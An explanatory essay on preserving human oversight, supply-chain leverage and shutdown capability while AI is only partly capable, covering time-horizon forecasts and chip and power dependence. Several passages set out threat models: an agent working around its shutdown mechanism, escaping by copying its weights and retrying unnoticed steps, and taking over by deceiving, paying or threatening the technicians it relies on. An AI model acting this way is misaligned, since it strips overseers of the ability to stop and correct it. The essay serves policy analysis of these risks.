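# Keeping human oversight, supply-chain control and the ability to shut AI down while AI is only partly capable

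## What do people want to keep control of, and what counts as partial capability?

Human control of artificial intelligence covers who decides what AI systems may do, who holds the things they run on, and who can switch them off. Much of the writing on it concerns future AI that surpasses people at everything. A narrower set of proposals concerns the *partial-capability period*, the years before that, when AI does a great deal of valuable work but still depends on people, and people can still stop it. These proposals call for *restraint*, a deliberate limit on what developers build AI to do, what companies and governments allow it to do, or what they put it in charge of.

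In late 2026, AI is still only partly capable. More than a billion people use it every week, according to an international report that Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, summarised. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at more than a full day of work. These models are strongest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The biggest gap is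 physical work. A model that scores well on tasks done at a keyboard still can't lay a cable, and people still build the data centres, run the chip factories and replace the parts that burn out.

### Training, weights, compute and agents

Developers train a model using software that processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. These numbers are the *model weights*. They are stored as a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, even without the developer's permission. *Compute* means the chips and processing power needed to train and run models.

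Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study of emergency power cuts, that running a model takes far less compute than training it. The sites that could run a given system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it, so a plan for stopping a running copy has to cover different sites than a rule about training does.

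A plain chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an *agent* takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, called agents the most consequential shift of the past year. Agents hold passwords, use the internet and may work for hours or days, whereas with a chatbot there was at least a person reading each reply.

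### Two tests

The first test of partial capability is whether AI still needs people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical analysis of when humans and AI keep benefiting each other, recommends that people monitor AI's dependence on them as well as its capability. This dependence is how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still requires humans. It would end with *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human were gone.

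According to one of the paper's theorems, only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage over it. The word "people" is therefore too broad. A firm that makes a part nobody else can make has a lot of leverage, while a town that supplies electricity to one data centre has little if the system could run just as well in the next county.

The second test is whether people can still stop the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people and institutions can assess what a system can do, recognise a dangerous process, and act while intervention would still work. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator tomorrow, American officials could not lawfully cut its power quickly. On a strict reading, some systems may therefore already be close to failing the second test, years before any system fails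 the first.

A system can meet either test without meeting the other. A stolen copy of a model running on rented servers still depends on technicians, but they cannot use that dependence to stop it because they do not know what they are servicing. A wholly robotic mine and power station might need no people to run it and still have a working circuit breaker. Both tests can also be partly met, so the period of partial capability is unlikely to end on a particular day.

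Neither test measures whether AI has reached "human level", which is harder to define than it looks. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, asked which tasks an AI has to do at human level (anything someone would pay for, only mental tasks, or daydreaming) and which humans set the level. Farm machinery long ago met the standard of replacing most people in their jobs. The first machine to match people at every skill will be far better than people at many of them, because machine skills are so uneven.

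Even a clean definition would measure the wrong thing. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", which they write as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do that matters at time t, and the second for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is shorthand and nobody can compute it. It is still useful shorthand. The gap can widen while AI stays well below human level, if companies connect a mediocre system to important decisions or deploy it everywhere at once. An AI that beats people at most mental work could, for its part, still need them for every chip it runs on.

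*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* warns against basing a decision to halt AI on capability alone, because such a rule gives any capable AI a reason to hide what it can do. Dependence on chip factories looks harder to hide, though this may not be true of every kind of dependence.

### Three things to keep in human hands

The first is **AI design**. For example, a bank can build its app to fill in a transfer but leave the customer to press "send". *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, argues that people should be deeply involved in what a system is doing and should not delegate key decisions to it, and that any autonomous system should come with guarantees that limit what it can do. It says designers should put human understanding first, even though AI systems might communicate more efficiently in ways people cannot follow. It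 also described most AI systems of its day as already having people at the centre, but agents that work for days fit that description less well.

Control over design also depends on who does the designing. *AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to design, train and test AI systems. If AI systems design better successors, which then do the same with little human input, the loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. In an early sign of this, a METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to weigh.

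The second is the **supply chain**. A supermarket's self-service tills stop working within days if nobody brings paper rolls or mends the scanners. AI depends on people in the same way, but for much scarcer goods. Keeping control of the supply chain means people still decide who gets chips, power and spare parts. It may also mean holding back from a fully *automated supply chain*, in which machines mostly run the mines, factories, logistics and power systems, with few human decisions and little human labour.

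The third is **shutdown**. *Shutdown capability* is the technical and practical means of stopping a particular AI system while it is running, like the emergency stop button on an escalator. Lawmakers call it a kill switch. Unlike an escalator, an AI agent might work around its shutdown mechanism. *Corrigibility* means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off without resisting.

Stopping dangerous AI development across companies or countries is a separate power from shutting down a single AI system. This power is called *halt capability*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, calls it an Off Switch. People often discuss the two powers together, but they have different requirements, and a country could have either one without the other. To shut down a runaway agent, someone has to find the hardware and act fast. To halt development,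 rivals have to agree to stop, and each needs *verification*, some way of checking that the others are keeping to the limit they accepted.

### Loss of control, and two meanings of "oversight"

Policy writers call the failure that these measures are meant to prevent *loss of control*. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND apply the term to "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues adopt this wording and distinguish loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary breakdowns. In both of those cases, there is an owner whom a government can order to act.

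The International AI Safety Report and other sources have their own definitions of loss of control. Somani and colleagues urge governments to agree on one, and note that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Although the definition is still disputed, California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require developers to assess and reduce loss-of-control threats (Pistillo, 2025, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*).

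In everyday policy use, "oversight" means people watching, understanding and being able to correct what an AI system or its developer does. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) think this combines two different activities, and that laws requiring "human oversight" may therefore require nothing definite. They use *control* for technical and operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure. They use *oversight* more narrowly, for reviews of what has already happened and for policy and governance measures. Its purpose is to detect failures, repair them or give someone a reason to avoid the next one.

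A car has both control and oversight. Its fuel-injection system works too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers set limits in advance and the machinery enforces them, which is control. The speedometer provides oversight by informing the driver, but it helps prevent a crash only because the car also has a brake. Manheim and Homewood argue that AI oversight meant to prevent harm likewise requires a means of control. An alarm that flags odd behaviour doesn't prevent harm if nobody can interrupt the behaviour. In their terms, RAND's definition of oversight is slightly off because it includes constraining an AI, which is control.

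The border between control and oversight is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as one component of a larger system that controls its own output. They concede that the choice depends partly on how management documents the arrangement. Their more substantial claim is that control requires either limits set beforehand or a person judging in real time. A general-purpose agent makes both difficult, because its possible actions are too varied to list and it may act faster than anyone can judge.

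### Turing, Wiener and Good

The idea of controlling machines by switching them off is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) considered what would happen if machines came to think better than people. He suggested that we could perhaps keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned this only briefly and did not ask whether it would work. He was troubled by the blow to human pride, which he thought would come even if the machines could be switched off. The talk also includes an early example of the gap between computing and physical work. Turing said that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine but not a bulldozer, though he was explaining what computation is rather than making a forecast about robots.

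Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, questioned whether people would switch a machine off in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine could escape human correction by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer. If it handles information too quickly for people to keep up, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner can stop the line at any time, but he goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's argument is still a strong short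 case that people's ability to stop a machine depends on information and time as well as switches.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would therefore build the machine first and then rely on it to solve the problem of control.

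Good, a British statistician, opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not arguing for restraint. He foresaw something like a partial-capability period, in which people and computers working closely together would produce the best intellectual work, as when a chess player uses a machine for routine calculation. He expected that by about 1980 the feats of this partnership would attract large grants for further development.

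## Why try to secure control now instead of later?

The case for using the partial-capability period to secure control has four premises:

1. People can still stop AI systems.
2. Their ability to do so will weaken.
3. Safeguards take years to build.
4. If people lose control, they may be unable to regain it.

If all four premises are true, it would be a mistake to wait for clear proof of danger, because by then there might be no time to build any controls. The premises mostly support building the ability to halt AI, which doesn't require anyone to halt it today.

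### Can people still stop AI systems?

People at the leading companies can mostly still control their AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also still needs people to do some of the work. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

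Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Users can also generally remove the safety measures, writes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. People can shut down the newest models because a few companies keep them on their own servers, but the safety of published models depends largely on their being weaker.

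### How fast could that ability weaken?

The usual evidence for a short window is METR's series of time horizons. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the best GPT-4 version of 2023 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, had one of an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the time horizon t months later would be

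H(t) = 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours.

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long as 27 hours. Reaching that length takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months, so a model would complete half of all month-long tasks by around September 2027. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours. Reaching that length takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, so a model would complete half of all year-long tasks by around autumn 2028.

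METR's time horizons depend on rough figures for how long tasks take people. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for the November tasks are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran METR's calculation with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

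With growth this fast, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the dates by only about four months. A change in the doubling time matters much more, and the doubling time has varied. In METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 it was about 196 days, nearly twice the current figure. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

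Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in horizons in 2023 and 2024 may have come from crossing this easy stretch. But a 27-hour horizon is far beyond it, so the finding casts more doubt on the older trend than on the current one.

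Naam (2026) makes a more damaging criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also considers possible replies, including that some of the tasks staff assigned may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

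A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI's real-work horizon grew at METR's pace, the gap would delay the extrapolated timeline by only 18 months. The length of the delay therefore depends on whether the horizon does grow that fast. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts.

| Assumption | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
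|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| Same pace, but the true horizon is 2.3 times longer | 5 months | 18 months |
| Same pace, but the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 14 months | 27 months |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 196 days | 17 months | 40 months |
| 16 minutes now (OpenAI's real work, 80% success), doubling every 3.6 months | 33 months | 46 months |

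Other evidence also suggests that the steep trend is limited to one kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Judgement is improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated one model's attempt to design a new AI test "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

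Forecasters have found it hard to judge how much weight to give a single result. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that measurement was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR used a harder set of tasks to measure it.

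### Why a time horizon does not measure the power to escape

Even if a model can complete half of all year-long software tasks in 2028, it could still be easy to switch off. To escape, it would have to copy its weights somewhere, pay for or steal chips to run on, and avoid the people looking for it. METR's tasks test software and research skills, without anyone trying to track down the model while it works.

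The 50% success rate is also a poor guide to whether a model could escape. If an escape took ten steps, each with an even chance of success, and any failure exposed the model, the plan would work about once in a thousand attempts. If nobody noticed the failures, the model could retry each step, and its chances would be good. The outcome therefore depends on how well the model is monitored as well as on its skill.

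A time horizon can also understate the danger. If a company has left a password with broad access where an agent can find it, copying the weights might be an hour's work, and models passed a one-hour time horizon in early 2025. The extrapolation is useful for showing how much AI capabilities could change while a legislature considers one bill. It can't predict when people would lose the ability to stop a system.

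Capability might also jump, leaving even less warning than the trend implies. The most likely cause is the automation of AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Based on this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, the forecaster among them who expected this soonest had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

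Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that an explosion would follow. He thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out the strongest claim, that such shortages would prevent any acceleration. A shortage could still slow progress later.

Outsiders might also miss a jump because the evidence was hidden. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report because the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial motive, and there may also be safety reasons to keep the details from rivals. A legislator waiting for public proof could therefore be waiting for something a company has good reason to withhold.

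A sudden jump in AI capability would overtake any safeguard that takes years to build. Some people conclude that planning is futile, but the possibility of a jump would be a better reason to start with measures that take months, such as emergency procedures, and to choose some controls that don't depend on accurately measuring what a model can do.

### How long do safeguards take?

Laws, treaties and chip factories can all take longer than the 22 months in the worked example. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Negotiators began work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994 and opened it for signature in 1996, but it is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a plant in Arizona in May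 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

Governments can move faster. In July 1963, after their countries had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators took under two weeks to complete a treaty banning all but underground tests. It took effect in October. California's Senate Bill 53 went from introduction to legal force in about a year, but the governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before, and counting from that bill the process took 23 months. In both cases the fast progress followed a longer effort, which supports starting early even if nobody intends to finish soon.

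Slow construction also restrains AI. A system that wanted chips of its own would have to wait as long for a factory as TSMC did. Kapoor and colleagues argue more broadly that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effect on society more than the pace of progress in capability will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags far behind its invention. If they are right, people will stay in charge of hospitals and power grids for longer than the time horizons suggest. But safeguards are organisational changes too, so a ministry that takes ten years to adopt AI may also take ten years to learn how to supervise it.

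Another reason to wait is that better AI could make safeguards easier to build. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and help build defences against dangerous agents. Aguirre hopes for something similar with formal verification, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it has some property, such as that a human can shut it down. Engineers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to extend it to much larger ones. Waiting may therefore help with technical safeguards, but it is much less likely to help with treaties and laws, which are slow because people with different interests have to agree.

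### Could people regain lost control?

People who lost control of AI might be able to regain it, depending on when they lost it. An AI system that seized control before it was self-sufficient would still need technicians, electricity and spare parts, which people could withhold. Once AI was self-sufficient, it would not need anyone's cooperation, and people would lose that leverage.

An AI system might take over while it still depends on people, as kings ruled the farmers and soldiers they depended on entirely. It could pay people to maintain its hardware, deceive them about what they were maintaining, threaten them, or work through a human group that wanted power for itself. The deadline for securing control therefore falls before AI becomes self-sufficient, but nobody knows how long before.

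An early takeover would at least be fragile, because technicians could discover it and refuse to work, and the parts would run out. The premise that people may be unable to regain control is therefore strong for a world with self-sufficient AI and weaker for the years before it. The premise matters even if it is uncertain, since Aguirre argues that rushing would be a worse mistake than waiting. If the world waits, it can still build superintelligence once it knows how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas if it rushes and fails, it may not get a second attempt.

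The weak point is "almost everyone". People dying of a disease now won't benefit from a cure that comes twenty years late. Aguirre accepts this and calls slower medical progress "a real cost". Kapoor and colleagues give the more ordinary example of self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers but which still meet resistance. Limits set too early can also cause deaths, and these are usually less visible than deaths from accidents.

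The inequality of the two mistakes also can't settle how strict a limit should be. In simple terms, a limit is worth having when

p × L > C,

where p is the amount by which it lowers the chance of permanently losing control, L is how bad that loss would be, and C is the benefit people give up. If L is enormous, almost any limit passes, including a nearly useless one. It makes more sense to compare limits with each other and prefer those that buy the most safety for the least benefit lost. Emergency shutdown drills would do well in such a comparison. A ban on medical AI would do badly.

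### How much restraint?

Aguirre would not build AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability, at least for now, and he would cap compute to prevent them. He considers a system with only one of these properties usually manageable, such as a bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two need serious care. He calls systems without all three "Tool AI" and wants them under strict control. For any autonomous system, that means the kind of guarantee used for other dangerous machinery, which gives a probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

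Aguirre thinks people could get nearly everything they want from such tools, since medicine and physics already have human experts who could use them. This is plausible for many sciences. The harder problem is that some products already on the market, such as agents that work alone for a day on anything from coding to mathematics, have a fair amount of all three properties. Banning that combination in 2026 would take products away from paying customers, which is politically harder than banning something that doesn't exist yet. Aguirre also acknowledges that managing the permitted tools would be difficult, and he worries about limits that leave power in a few hands.

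In an essay on AI that builds AI, Anthropic asks for less. It says the world should have the option to slow down, which would mean building in advance the ability to halt and the verification rivals would need, without committing anyone to halt. OpenAI's stated view is similar. The company says the benefits of automated research don't justify pursuing rapid recursive self-improvement unconditionally, and that going ahead should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. Both companies continue to build more capable models.

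Kapoor and colleagues disagree that slowing AI down is the main way to keep society safe. They accept that AI will be transformative and that delay can buy valuable time, but they object when preserving things as they are becomes a goal in itself. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe. They also doubt that AI will soon conduct AI research on its own. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

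Their priority is resilience, meaning a society that can absorb failures and attacks whichever model causes them. Resilience has a clear advantage over controls on a few companies if capable models will be widely available anyway. It is a weaker answer to a permanent loss of control, because a society can only recover from a failure that leaves it able to act. But resilience and shutdown capability work well together. A hospital that has practised a week without its AI system can cope with having it switched off, and an official deciding whether to switch it off will know that patients can still get care.

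## How much does AI still depend on people, and could that dependence be kept?

If people have to secure control before AI becomes self-sufficient, it matters how close self-sufficiency is. The best place to look is the supply chain that makes AI chips and keeps them running. Machines already do most of the routine work there, but people do the repairs, the odd jobs and much of the diagnosis when something goes wrong.

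### From a quartz mine to a running chip

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin discs cut from large silicon crystals. The crystals grow from molten silicon in quartz crucibles, and impure quartz would contaminate them. An estimated 70% to 90% of the world's crucibles are made from quartz mined at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, according to Rewind Asheville's *One Spruce Pine high purity quartz maker back operating*. Sibelco, one of two companies that mine there, has two ore bodies, two processing plants and two chemical purification plants.

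In September 2024, Hurricane Helene shut both companies down. Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here* described a deserted plant whose workers were out helping their neighbours. A geologist told Hunterbrook that a replacement refinery would take several months to build even if someone found similar quartz elsewhere, and that Sibelco kept the process secret. He feared that all chip production might stop within six months. Sibelco prevented this by restarting within weeks, and its chief executive thanked the employees. Heavy machinery does most of the digging at Spruce Pine, but it could not have reopened the site by itself.

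A handful of companies grow silicon crystals and slice them into wafers. The furnaces automatically control the temperature and the slow pull of the crystal, but people load and clean them and replace the crucibles, which soon wear out. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. Its engineers install and service the machines at customers' plants.

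Chip plants are the most automated link in the AI supply chain. At TSMC's site in Arizona, about 700 sealed pods carry wafers between machines (Evertiq, *Inside Fab 21*, 2026) on overhead tracks (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC gives an ultra rare video look inside its fabs*). Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* quotes a TSMC executive as saying that each plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines and that AI now schedules their work because the job has become too big for people to manage. The article also says that the plants no longer need many engineers. That claim is hard to reconcile with TSMC's workforce, which includes about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff in Arizona and 83,825 employees in total. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* gives a projection of more than 100,000 employees by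 the end of 2026.

These people mostly keep the machines working. In one job notice, TSMC asks for staff to maintain equipment, diagnose faults and fix them. In an example from *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a guide to how chip plants use data, finished chips switch on at the wrong voltage, so engineers suspect the one or two machines that lay down a particular insulating layer and search those machines' signals and maintenance records for the cause. Software narrows the search, but an engineer still has to finish it. Packaging, which joins chips and memory into a working unit, has become a bottleneck for AI chips, and TSMC plans a training base for packaging engineers, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year*.

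Finished chips go to data centres, where they break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training the models, includes a rare public count of failures. In 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and nearly half of those stops came from a faulty chip or its memory. Software handled almost all the restarts, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times, but technicians still had to replace the broken parts.

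Electricity is similar. Software balances supply and demand from second to second, and a solar farm can run for weeks without a visit. But people repair lines after storms, replace transformers and restart the grid after a blackout.

General-purpose robots are not ready to take over these jobs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a robot can't improve by practice unless something reliably checks whether it did the task, and that practice costs money in damage, resets and human help. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), future progress depends on good training data, and humanoid robots are promising for specialised roles in industry and healthcare. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that most of them can't do much useful work, so buyers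 mainly want them for research or marketing.

| Stage | What machines mostly do | What people still do | If the people stopped work (rough estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and wafers | Digging, crystal growth | Refining know-how, crucible changes, repairs | Chip production slows within months |
| Chip plants | Moving wafers, scheduling | Maintenance, fault-finding | Few new chips within days or weeks |
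| Data centres | Restarting failed jobs | Replacing chips, mending cooling | Capacity shrinks over months and years |
| Power | Balancing the grid | Line repairs, restarts | Blackouts within days or weeks |

A power failure would disrupt an AI immediately, while a stoppage in mining would take years to affect one that already has its chips. AI can also depend on human labor without people being in charge. In chip plants, AI decides which wafer goes to which machine, and people fix what breaks.

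### Would worn-out chips stop an AI that had no people?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. People run the power plants, and much of the knowledge of chipmaking is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. Chips last about 5 to 7 years, so the AI would soon need new ones, with nobody to make them.

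The figure of 5 to 7 years sounds like a deadline, but chips don't all fail together. If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is

S(t) = (1 − f)^t,

and half are gone after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − f) years. If 10% fail each year, that takes about 7 years. If 3% fail, it takes about 23.

| Years without new chips | Still working at 10% a year | Still working at 3% a year |
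|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 20 | 12% | 54% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 30% |

Both failure rates are assumptions. Meta's count implies a rate of 8% or 9% a year, close to the higher one, though its chips were running at full load and some of the faulty ones may have been repairable. The formula also leaves out aging, which would make failures more common over time. Still, by this formula, an AI that could run on 1% of its original chips would have about 44 years even at the higher rate.

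More efficient software would extend this further. To keep the same number of copies running while losing 10% of its chips a year, an AI would have to get about 11% more out of each remaining chip every year. Cotra thinks an AI population might at first grow this way, by distilling itself into smaller models, but she expects these gains to run out.

Electricity would be a problem much sooner. Without people, the grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and most data centres would fail with it. The usual reply is that an AI could do without the grid, because a few robots could connect salvaged chips to solar panels, which last about 30 years, and collect more of both from abandoned houses and data centres. That would give the AI decades to learn to make chips by simpler methods. Electron-beam machines, for example, can draw finer patterns than today's best lithography machines. They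 are far too slow for commercial chipmaking, but an AI in no hurry could build many of them.

That reply is enough to refute the claim that worn-out chips would *soon* stop an AI, but it assumes robots that can strip a data centre, rewire a solar panel and repair one another. An AI without such robots would run out of power long before it ran out of chips.

AI Impacts has a better argument. An AI that had never run a power grid or a chip plant would risk its survival if it tried to do without people, and practising chipmaking would be much easier for people to notice than lying about its goals. The weakness is that people may ask AI to practise. A chip company that wants a cheaper night shift would train AI in exactly these skills, and nobody would find it suspicious.

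### How soon could AI do without people?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) predicts that AI that can survive and multiply without people might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Her definition requires AI to be deployed as well as capable, so AI that could run every power station wouldn't count as self-sufficient if people still ran them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she explains that she expects any gap between capability and deployment to be short because AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate themselves. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

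In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated the forecast with Cotra. He gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. His main reason is that robots keep taking longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about a wheeled robot that delivered lunches at four miles an hour. It worked well and looked about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although they needed no big technical breakthrough.

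Lee and Cotra also disagree about how much hands hold robots back. Lee thinks current robots are nowhere near matching the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. Denain and Rivière give each of them some support. Better software has often made up for crude hardware, and one company does high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (the motors that move its joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many precision gears. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs, though the machines they operate might first need bigger knobs.

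His argument about repair is harder to answer. The number of robots at work is roughly

fleet = robots made per year × working life in years.

Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand took off at the end of 2027. At 3 million a year, robots that last ten years would give a fleet of 30 million. If each robot lasted only a week, as in Lee's example of one with a bad elbow motor, and nobody could repair them, the fleet would never exceed about 58,000. So a graph of rising production, which Cotra would like to extrapolate, is of little use for predicting the size of the fleet without published data on how long the robots last.

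AI also depends on people's *tacit knowledge*, the know-how they have but haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure it is profitable, because a chip plant without people would save some salaries but might not make chips any faster. The shortage of trained staff at TSMC weakens his argument, since a company that can't find enough engineers has a reason to automate besides saving on wages.

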